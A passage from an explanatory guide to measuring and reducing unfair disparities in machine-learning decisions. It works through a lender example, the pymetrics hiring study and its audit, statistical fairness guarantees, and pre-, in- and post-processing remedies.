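with 620 and 96 being the numbers approved. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.90. Intervals calculated like this contain the true ratio in about 95% of samples. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, the lender would still measure 0.77 or less about a third of the time. It has strong evidence that the model approves group B less often, but little evidence about which side of the four-fifths threshold the true ratio is on.

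The table keeps the approval rates at 62% and 48% and changes only the number of applicants.

| Applicants in A | Applicants in B | z | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.51 to 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.7 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 4.1 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19.9 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Adding almost a million people to group A barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from group B. If the groups kept their present proportions, the lender would need about 26,000 applicants to bring the top of the interval below 0.8.

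With enough data, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. If the lender had a million applicants in each group and approved 62.0% of one and 61.8% of the other, z would be 2.9.

A check that finds no significant gap doesn't show that the groups' rates are equal. The model's measured true positive rate is 90% in both groups, but group B has only 80 people who would repay, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in one group's favour to 7 points in the other's. A lender that wants to claim a gap is small should compare the end of the interval farthest from zero with the largest gap it will accept.

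When a metric has no convenient formula for its chance error, software can estimate that error by bootstrapping: it redraws the records at random many times, allowing repeats, and measures how much the metric varies. Like the formulas, bootstrapping measures only chance error, so it won't reveal wrong labels or a test set drawn from the wrong people.

### Slicing by several traits

Samples shrink quickly when an engineer combines traits. The 95% interval for group B's approval rate is 41% to 55%. If half of the group's 200 members are women, and the model approves 48% of them, the interval for women is 38% to 58%. Splitting the women into four equal age bands leaves 25 in each, and the interval at the same approval rate widens to 28% to 68%. Splitting each band equally across five regions leaves five women in each subgroup.

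Checking one trait at a time keeps the samples large but can miss a severe gap, as in the earlier example of the employer with four subgroups. Checking every combination is rarely practical. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) reports that the traits listed in California's consumer privacy law can define more than 5.7 billion subgroups in US census data. The toolkit it describes finds the worst subgroup by optimisation, without testing each one. It scores a subgroup by the difference between its share of the people with a favourable outcome and its share of those without one. Our group B makes up 13% of approvals and 21% of refusals, so its score is 0.08. In invented data where every race and every age band has the same approval rate, the search returns "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18" with a score of 0.11.

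This score needs far less data than a comparison of approval rates, because a few people can't produce a high score by chance. But it can stay low even when a small subgroup fares very badly. If the lender refused all 12 members of a subgroup, the score would be only 0.025.

According to Matilla and colleagues, Fairlearn doesn't search for the worst subgroup. AIF360 has one search method, which uses a non-standard definition of bias. FairTest divides people into subgroups step by step, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

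Searching for the worst subgroup tends to exaggerate its gap, because a subgroup can rank worst partly through chance variation in the sample. An engineer should measure that subgroup again on records the search didn't use.

### Correcting for many tests

Suppose the lender tests 100 slices at the 5% level and the model treats all of them equally. The lender should still expect about five false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

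The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result must have a p-value below 0.0005 to count as significant. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The lender's gap of 14 points, with a p-value of about 0.0002, would still be significant, but many smaller real gaps would not.

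The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The engineer sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k results.

Suppose ten slices have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five values above 0.05. The first five Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The first four slices meet their limits and the rest do not, so the engineer flags four. The engineer would flag five with no correction and one with Bonferroni.

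### A hiring vendor's four million applications

An engineer must also choose which decisions to pool. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. It recommends 80 of the Black and 50 of the white applicants to the warehouse, and 30 of the Black and 60 of the white applicants to the bank. Pooled, the vendor recommends 110 people from each group, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1, but at the bank alone it is 0.5.

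*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real hiring data to show how much pooling can hide. The study covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as attitude to risk, and a model for each position compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. The models recommended 58% of applicants per position on average, and employers were likely to reject the rest without further review.

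The researchers counted adverse impact where a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
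|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

In the pooled data, the vendor recommended Black applicants at 90% of the white rate, and no racial group had a ratio below 0.8. An earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers reached the same result. But about one in ten of the individual positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

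Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the 26% figure as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 31%.

Pooling hid most of the adverse impact even when the jobs were similar. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each position separately, as US guidelines already require employers to do. However, official guidance on New York City's hiring law appears to let a vendor combine data from many employers.

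Measuring each position separately gives little evidence about positions with few applicants. Suppose a position has 30 applicants from each of two groups, and the model recommends 18 from one group. The model would have to recommend 10 or fewer from the other, a ratio of 0.56 or less, for z to reach 1.96. Many positions with a true ratio of 0.7 would therefore pass the test. When a position fails, the test rules out chance as an explanation for the whole gap, but chance may still explain part of it. A position with a measured ratio of 0.75 may have a true ratio above 0.8, and the same is possible for our lender's model.

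Missing data adds to the uncertainty. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they couldn't count affected applicants who gave no race, and couldn't test positions where too few applicants gave one. The rates could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race performed differently from those who didn't.

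Positions with an adverse impact on women as a whole received only 0.6% of women's applications, but when race was combined with sex, positions with an adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications. Part of the increase may come from the method. Each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to be higher when there are more groups, partly by luck. The z-test doesn't correct for choosing the comparison group after seeing its rate.

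The researchers also looked at whether the same individuals were rejected repeatedly. Group comparisons can't protect against this, because every position could satisfy the four-fifths rule while rejecting the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Some employers shared the same model, and applicants' game results were reused across applications for 330 days.

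None of this establishes that an employer broke the law. The researchers couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, how well applicants would have done the jobs, or whom the employers hired. The results also may not apply to other vendors, such as those that screen CVs.

### How the same vendor passed an audit

The adverse impact is surprising because pymetrics tested its models for it before release. The company ran each model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had given their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. If a model's impact ratio was below 0.8 for race or sex, the company would retrain or abandon it.

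In 2020 the company paid Northeastern University to audit this process. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the auditors received the money before they delivered their findings, could publish unfavourable results, and kept their tests secret from the company. They read the source code and seven completed model-building files, one with its data. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the training data, but failed. They found that the software did not stop an employee from uploading an untested model, although the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

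*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report by auditors Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concludes that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to stated limits. *Can AI be Accountable?* still cited the case in 2025 as "one example of accountable AI done well".

The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. The audit covered pre-release tests on the bias group, but not combinations of race and sex, models customised for particular clients, or the company's yearly checks on real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues measured results for the people who applied for each job. Black applicants to an investment bank may play the games differently from Black players in a general database, so a model can pass on one group and fail on the other. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) gave a similar reason for checking models after release, writing that the applicant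 pool "can highly impact hiring flow".

The different cut-offs may also have contributed. The pre-release tests used the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, while the later study counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Sampling error is a less likely explanation because the bias group was large. A larger group would only have given a more precise measurement of the same unrepresentative population.

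### What a statistical guarantee covers

A statistical guarantee states that the gap in a defined population is below a limit, with a stated level of confidence. Segal, Adi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, designed a test that gives such a guarantee for any finished model. An outside tester draws a fresh random sample and runs the model on it. Suppose the measured gap in error rates is d, the limit is ε, the permitted chance of a wrong certificate is δ, and there are G groups and Y possible outcomes. The tester can certify the model if d is below ε and every group has at least

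n = 2 / (ε − d)² × ln(2GY / δ)

people in the sample.

Our lender's model makes mistakes on 14% of group A and 16% of group B, so d is 0.02. To certify with 95% confidence that the gap is below 10 points, the lender would need 2 / 0.08² × ln(160), or about 1,600 people from each group. For a limit of 5 points, it would need about 11,300. With the 200 people it has in group B, it could certify only that the gap is below about 25 points.

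An ordinary 95% interval for the same gap has an upper end of about 7.5 points. The formula requires more data because it must hold for any model, population and sample size, whereas the ordinary interval relies on an approximation that works well in large samples. A model that fails this test may still be fair. Segal and colleagues couldn't certify some fair models because the samples were too small.

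The model's maker must not see the sample in advance, or it could build a model that is fair only on those records. If fresh data is too expensive, Segal and colleagues suggest randomly altering known records, but this works only if the alterations affect fair and unfair models differently. A team that tests several models on the same sample should divide δ by the number of models.

**Seldonian algorithms**, introduced in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), build the test into training. The user sets a limit and a permitted failure probability. The algorithm returns a model only if the data supports the claim that the model meets the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

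One version trains a candidate model on part of the data, then uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on the model's gap. Suppose our lender limits the gap in approval rates to 10 points, and a candidate has a measured gap of 5 points on 1,200 held-out records. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 11 points, which is over the limit, so the candidate is rejected and the lender gets no model. The lender can keep its old lending rule or collect more data, but some organisations have no safe rule to fall back on.

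*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) defines the failure probability as the chance that the algorithm returns an unfair model, and counts "No Solution Found" as fair. An algorithm that returned "No Solution Found" in 96% of runs and an unfair model in the other 4% would therefore satisfy a 5% limit, even though every model it produced was unfair. For this reason, the paper has a second goal, which is that the chance of finding a fair model, if a useful one exists, should approach 100% as the data grows.

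A Seldonian algorithm can certify only the model it returns. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such an algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. A lender that buys its model from a vendor would therefore need a separate test.

**Provably fair representations** limit the gap that any model trained on them can create. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same data record. A model trained on those records can't distinguish between people in the same cell, so its largest possible gap depends on how the groups are distributed across the cells.

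Suppose the lender sorts its applicants into three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of group B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The most unequal rule approves cell 1 and refuses cell 3, which produces a gap of 20 points whatever it does with cell 2. No model whose only input is the cell can produce a larger gap. FARE adds a margin for sampling error to get a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

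On a health dataset with age as the protected trait, one FARE model was 79.3% accurate, with a measured gap in selection rates of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other models on the same records, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every model's gap stayed below the limit. But a guarantee of 39 points is weak. Across five other prediction tasks on the dataset, the limits ranged from 12 to 73 points, and models with lower limits were generally less accurate. The guarantee also no longer holds if a lender adds back a feature such as the applicant's postcode.

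### When the applicants change

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the sample. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of models that predict income from US state data. Models trained on 2014 data could be less accurate on 2018 data and have a larger gap in selection rates.

A change in who applies can change the measured gap, even if the model stays the same. Suppose half of group B's applicants are self-employed, and the model approves 36% of them and 60% of the others, which gives the overall rate of 48%. If the self-employed share rises to 75%, group B's approval rate falls to 42% and the impact ratio drops from 0.77 to 0.68.

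A lender can prepare for this kind of change if it can predict its size. If the self-employed share stays between 40% and 60%, the ratio will lie between 0.74 and 0.81, before allowing for sampling error. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and others that takes either the exact future proportions or a range for each, and returns no model if it can't guarantee fairness under them. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, offer guarantees that hold across a range of group proportions without requiring the lender to know which will occur.

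The lender's range of 0.74 to 0.81 also assumes the model will keep approving 36% of group B's self-employed applicants. If a recession cut their incomes, the model would probably approve a smaller share of them, and the ratio could fall below 0.74 even if the mix of applicants stayed the same.

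## How the remedies work

A remedy changes the pipeline to reduce the difference between groups on a chosen measure. Engineers classify remedies by the stage at which they are applied. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes how a finished model's outputs become decisions. A team can also choose a different model or change the rules for how the model is used.

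The choice of remedy depends partly on access to the model and to group data. A lender that buys scores from a vendor can't retrain the model, and one that doesn't know its applicants' groups can't set a threshold for each group.

| Remedy | Stage | What the team must be able to change | Group data for past records | Group data for each new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More records or features | Data | Data collection and training | To find out who is missing or poorly predicted | No |
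| A different label | Data | The label and training | To compare possible labels | No |
| Repaired features | Data | The inputs, in training and in use | Yes | Yes |
| Reweighing or relabelling | Data | The training data | Yes | No |
| Penalties, adversaries and constraints | Training | The training procedure | Yes | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Outputs | The rule applied to the score | Yes, usually with outcomes | Yes |
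| Referring borderline cases | Outputs | The rule applied to the score, and staffing | To check the result | No |
| Searching for another model | Model choice | Most of the pipeline | To measure each candidate | No |
| Different terms or policies | Outside the model | The lender's own rules | To check the result | No |

### Changing the data

More records help when a model has seen too few people from a group. Fairlearn recommends balanced samples over samples that mirror the population, which for our lender would mean about as many records from group B as from group A. More records don't help much if the features contain little information about the group. The length of a credit history, for example, reveals little about people who have just arrived in a country. The lender would need a new feature for them, such as a record of rent payments.

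Changing the label means training the model to predict a different outcome, such as a hospital predicting illness instead of cost. A lender might label anyone who was ever 30 days late as a defaulter. If people in group B are more often paid irregularly, they may pay late but still repay in full. A label based on final repayment would stop penalising them for paying late.

Reweighing keeps every record and label but changes how much each record counts in training. The weight for a group g and an outcome y is

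weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y).

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. If the lender's training data has the same make-up as our 1,200 applicants, the weight for people in group B who repaid is (200 / 1,200) × (680 / 1,200) / (80 / 1,200) = 1.42.

| Group and outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
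|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 600 | 0.94 | 567 |
| A, defaulted | 400 | 1.08 | 433 |
| B, repaid | 80 | 1.42 | 113 |
| B, defaulted | 120 | 0.72 | 87 |

After weighting, borrowers who repaid make up 57% of each group. Training multiplies the loss on each record by that record's weight, so misjudging a group B borrower who repaid adds about twice as much to the loss as misjudging one who didn't.

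Reweighing doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the features predicted repayment perfectly, the model would make no errors to weight and would still approve the groups at those rates. In the experiments in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018), reweighing often left a substantial disparity.

Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes. The engineer trains a first model, finds the records closest to its decision boundary, and flips enough of their labels to equalise the groups' base rates. Our lender would record about 33 good borrowers in group A as defaulters and about 33 defaulters in group B as good borrowers, then train the final model on the altered data. If the original labels were accurate, this makes about 66 of them false. If they were biased against group B, it may correct some of them, but a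 record can be close to the boundary and still have the right label.

A recent alternative, from *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025), changes the group column. It reassigns randomly chosen people with the favourable label from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one until group and label are uncorrelated. The lender would record about 77 of group A's good borrowers as members of B. The method can work only if the model uses the group column, so the lender would also need to know each new applicant's group. A second version adjusts the number of people reassigned to counteract proxies.

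Feature repair makes a feature's values similar across groups. One method, the disparate impact remover, replaces each value with one based on its rank within the person's group. If the 70th percentile of income is $60,000 in group A and $45,000 in group B, applicants with those incomes get the same repaired value. The order of incomes within each group stays the same. Repaired income no longer predicts group membership, but the repair also removes any real information in the $15,000 difference. Because the method repairs one feature at a time, a combination of repaired features can still reveal the group.

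Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) tested four data remedies in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* and reported that feature repair had little effect. But their figures for feature repair compare the groups' labels before any training, which feature repair does not change. Reweighing brought the impact ratio in the labels to exactly 1, as its formula ensures.

The other two remedies in that study rewrite the records. Learned fair representations replace each person's features with a coarser description meant to keep what predicts the outcome and hide the group. Optimised pre-processing randomly alters features and labels to shrink the gap, with limits on how far any record may change. A rewritten dataset can pass a fairness check because it has become useless for training. In Oldfield and colleagues' run on German credit data, the learned representation labelled all 1,000 applicants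 as good risks, which made the gap zero but left nothing for a model to learn.

### Changing the training

The simplest training remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that the procedure minimises:

total = error rate + λ × gap.

The engineer chooses λ, the weight on the gap. Suppose one model has an error rate of 14% and a gap in approval rates of 14 points, and another has an error rate of 17% and a gap of 4 points. The procedure selects the first if λ is below 0.3 and the second if λ is above 0.3. A penalty doesn't guarantee any particular gap, so the engineer has to try several values of λ.

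A constraint sets the limit directly, for example by allowing only models whose approval rates differ between groups by less than 5 percentage points. Approval rates are hard for many training procedures to handle because they change in jumps as people's scores cross the threshold. Many methods therefore enforce a weaker condition, such as no correlation between group and score, and they work only with certain types of model.

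Adversarial training adds a second model, called the adversary, which predicts each person's group from the first model's output. The first model learns to predict repayment while making the adversary fail. If the output carries no information about the group, the scores satisfy demographic parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so it can succeed only by finding group differences in the output among people with the same outcome. Adversarial training usually requires a neural network or another model that learns in small steps. An adversary's failure doesn't prove that the output carries no information about the group, because a stronger adversary might still find some.

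The reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in the paper that gave rise to Fairlearn, can enforce a limit with any training algorithm that accepts weighted records. It works as a repeated game between a learner, which trains models, and a second player, which puts a price on breaking the fairness limit:

1. All prices start out equal and cancel each other out, so the learner trains the most accurate model it can.
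2. The second player measures how far each group's approval rate is from the overall rate. It raises the price of any breach, and the price grows exponentially as breaches accumulate. The algorithm is called exponentiated gradient for this reason.
3. The prices become costs on individual records, and the learner trains a new model to minimise the total cost.
4. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its average strategy.

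Suppose every wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. After some rounds, the method adds 0.04 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtracts 0.20 from the penalty for approving anyone in group B. These adjustments balance because A is five times as large as B. Refusing someone whose chance of repaying is r has an expected penalty of r, and approving them has an expected penalty of 1 − r plus the adjustment. A model given each applicant's group would therefore approve members of A whose chance of repaying is above 52% and members of B whose chance is above 40%.

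The finished model doesn't need group membership as an input. If it lacks that input, it applies the average adjustment for people with the same features. In the postcode where 45 of 60 applicants belong to group B, that average is −0.14, so the threshold falls to 43% for everyone who lives there. If no other feature reveals group membership, the threshold elsewhere stays at about 50%. Because the remedy works through proxies, it helps group A's members in that postcode but not group B's members outside it.

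The game produces several models and a probability for each. Suppose one model approves 62% of group A and 48% of group B, and another approves 60% of A and 64% of B. Using the second for a randomly chosen 78% of applicants and the first for the rest gives both groups an approval rate of about 60%. Two identical applicants can then get different decisions by chance.

A lender that finds this unacceptable can use grid search instead, which tries a range of penalty weights for violating the fairness constraints, trains one model for each combination of weights, and keeps the best. This is practical for two groups. With 20 values per weight, demographic parity requires 20 models for two groups but 8,000 for four, and equalised odds for four groups requires 64 million.

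The limit applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can exceed it. If the lender sets the limit at 5 points, group B's rate can be 5 points below the overall rate and group A's 1 point above it, a gap of 6 points. If the two groups were of equal size, the gap could be 10 points.

The method can handle demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It cannot handle predictive parity or calibration, because those concern people who received a certain decision or score, and that set of people changes with every new model. The original algorithm handles only yes-or-no predictions, usually with one criterion at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to predictions with more than two possible answers.

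It isn't always clear from the documentation what a remedy can do. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, found that for 11 of the 13 remedies they checked in AIF360, it wasn't clear whether the remedy could handle more than two groups. According to Fairlearn, all of its remedies can.

### Changing the outputs

A lender with a finished model can set a different score threshold for each group. To match group A's selection rate of 62%, the lender would have to approve 124 members of group B. Only 80 members of B would repay, so precision there would be at most 80 / 124, or 65%, compared with 75% now. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $200, group B's loans would go from a profit of $2,400 to a loss of at least $800.

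The lender could instead keep the total at 716 loans and approve about 60% of each group. That would mean 23 more approvals in group B and 23 fewer in group A. Precision in B would then be at most 67%.

Equal opportunity needs one threshold per group, set where the true positive rates match. Equalised odds is harder because two rates must match at once. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, solve this with a coin flip. Suppose that another model produces these rates:

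| Group and threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, 70% | 70% | 10% |
| A, 60% | 83% | 20% |
| A, 50% | 90% | 30% |
| B, 55% | 80% | 20% |

No single threshold for group A gives rates of 80% and 20%. But the lender could approve everyone in A who scores above 70%, refuse everyone below 50%, and flip a coin for those in between. A's rates would then be 80% and 20% on average, halfway between the rates at the two thresholds.

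The coin flip makes decisions about group A worse and does not improve decisions about group B. In general, a rule that satisfies equalised odds can perform only as well as the score does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to find better features for that group. Until the lender finds them, it will refuse loans to some applicants in group A because of the coin flip.

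This method needs only each applicant's score and group, plus a sample with known outcomes to set the thresholds, so it suits a lender that buys its scores. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying, no other way of satisfying equalised odds is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that real scores fall short of this, and their own method was sometimes more accurate. Using an applicant's group in live decisions also raises legal questions that most training remedies avoid.

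The adjustment uses only scores, groups and outcomes, so it can't take account of why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations. In one, the score draws on something like the language people speak at home, which reveals their group but has no other bearing on repayment. In the other, the score depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would call only the first score discriminatory, but the statistics can be identical in both situations, and the method then makes the same correction.

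Reject option classification changes only the decisions the model is least sure about. The lender chooses a band around its threshold, such as scores from 45% to 55%, and within that band approves applicants from group B, the disadvantaged group, and refuses those from group A. This has the same effect as setting the threshold at 45% for group B and 55% for group A.

The lender could also refer everyone in the band to a member of staff. It wouldn't need to know anyone's group, but the review only helps if the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as a letter explaining a missed payment. Reviewers can also widen the gap, as Green and Chen's participants did when they judged defendants, so the lender should measure the gap in the final decisions as well as in the model's.

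### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can be about equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. A less discriminatory alternative is a model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have to look for such an alternative before they use a model with a disparate impact. Engineers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so they can measure each version's disparity at the same time.

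To search for a less discriminatory model, the lender decides how much accuracy it can give up, then trains many candidates with different features, settings and ways of filling in missing data. It discards those that aren't accurate enough and, of those left, picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, distinguishes a "vertical" search within one type of model from a "horizontal" search across types.

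The definition of "accurate enough" can decide the result. The Upstart investigators counted a candidate model as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the existing model's. Several candidates with smaller disparities passed, but Upstart rejected the method because it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides reached an impasse.

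Both sides were partly right. Our lender's model has an error rate of 14.3% on 1,200 applicants, with a 95% interval of about 12.4% to 16.3%. A candidate with a 16% error rate falls within that interval and would count as equivalent, even though it makes 20 more mistakes on the same people. But a company can rule out every alternative by adding requirements, such as matching the model's false positive rate as well as its accuracy. Black and colleagues therefore want to require companies to justify how they define performance.

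The easiest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to repeat the same training procedure with different random choices. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025) did this thousands of times on three public datasets. The largest and smallest disparities often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by hundredths of a percent on average. Their samples had 3,000 records, and they expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

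They also provide a rule for when to stop. After t models, with a permitted error probability of δ, the chance that the next model will beat the best so far is at most

p = 1 − ((t − 1) / δ + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1)).

The next model can at most eliminate the gap, so the expected gain is at most p times the smallest gap found. If the lender's best model has a gap of 8 points and δ is 5%, then after 100 models, one more would reduce the gap by at most 0.6 points on average. After 1,000 models, it would reduce the gap by at most 0.08 points. The lender stops when that reduction is worth less than the cost of training another model. The bound is cautious because it allows for the possibility that any better model has no gap. It also assumes that chance makes each new best model's gap look smaller than it is by at least as much as it did for the previous best model.

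The smallest gap found in a search is probably small partly by luck, as in a search for the worst subgroup, so the lender needs to measure the chosen model again on fresh records. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained a model up to 100 times on income data, chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on another. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen model's gap on the new records shrank on average with no loss of usefulness, but that model was less likely to be the best of the candidates.

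In a lawsuit, there may be no fresh records left. Laufer and colleagues show that if no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one existing dataset and has no disparity on another, by fitting it to the people in those datasets. A claimant can also use data from after the model's release to choose between two models that looked the same to the lender when it built them. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on future applicants, and be suspicious of very complex alternatives.

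A failed search shows only that the lender found nothing better among the candidates it tried, on the data it had, by its own definition of "accurate enough". The stopping rule of Hays and colleagues is limited in the same way, because it covers only one training procedure fixed in advance. A different label or a new feature might still produce a better model.

A lender also can't usually argue that a less discriminatory alternative is mathematically impossible. Someone who already knew every outcome could approve all 680 of our good applicants and 40 of group B's defaulters. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 60%, with 40 mistakes instead of 172. Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule with no disparity and no loss of usefulness exists unless the original model is already very accurate, but this doesn't mean that a real model could find it. They also show that finding the least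 discriminatory rule is computationally intractable in general, but that a lender with full information about the population could efficiently get very close.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether any alternative is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. The test may find no evidence of such an alternative because the sample is too small.

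Outsiders are badly placed to search for better models. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward methods need the trained model or much of its training data. Lenders have both but don't always search. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of lenders' compliance programmes, describes one firm that searched thoroughly and another that often didn't test its models at all, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. Many participants said they could end up writing justifications for regulators instead of looking for better models.

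### Changing the rules around the model

A disparity can come from outside the model. The CFPB investigated the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota over policies that let dealers charge customers a higher interest rate than the finance company required. It found the policies discriminatory and named three alternatives in each case, all of which would have cost the companies some interest revenue. No change to a credit model would have affected the dealers' markups.

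A lender can also make a refusal less harmful. Under our model, the lender refuses 68 people who would repay. If it offered all refused applicants a small first loan, those 68 would lose less, and the lender would learn how some of the refused applicants repay. It wouldn't need to know anyone's group to make the offer, but it would need group data to check which groups accept and on what terms.

The last option is not to use the model, for instance because the only available label is badly biased. The lender then goes back to its old rule or its loan officers. Their decisions may have a larger gap than the model's, so the lender should measure that gap on the same applicants before dropping the model.

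## Choosing a remedy and checking that it holds

Our lender has a long list of remedies and needs to know which works best. Researchers have compared them many times, but often in ways that favoured the newest method. A remedy that works in a test can also stop working once the model is in use.

### Comparing remedies on equal terms

Setting a separate score threshold for each group is one of the simplest remedies, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested those claims and found that none of the methods they could run did better. They also identified two errors in earlier comparisons.

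One error was that researchers usually set the thresholds to make error rates exactly equal but let the rival methods leave a small gap. Suppose separate thresholds give our lender equal error rates and an accuracy of 82%, and a new training method gives a gap of 4 points and an accuracy of 84%. The thresholds might also have reached 84% with a gap of 4 points, so these results don't show that the new method is better. Cruz and Hardt wrote software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

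The other error was to compare methods that started from different models. If the new method runs on a better type of model, its extra accuracy may have nothing to do with the remedy. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model that a fairness method has produced and choose the thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are, so they can compare models before any remedy.

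They tested 20 combinations of model and method, with 50 versions of each on every dataset, for a total of 11,000 trained models. Most of the data came from a US census survey and covered four racial groups. On each dataset, they picked the model with the most accurate unprocessed scores and adjusted its thresholds. At every permitted gap in true and false positive rates between groups, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any other. The reductions approach was among the best of the other methods, but took about ten times as long to train as a plain model.

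Hardt helped invent the threshold method, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but the code is public. The result covers one family of criteria and tabular data, not images or text. It also depends on the scores being close to the best possible, which Cruz and Hardt think theirs probably were.

### Results that change with the set-up

Separate thresholds for each group have worked less well elsewhere. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied Fairlearn's version to eight test cases to equalize selection rates. The gap in selection rates between groups shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it started above 20 percentage points, and grew in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5.

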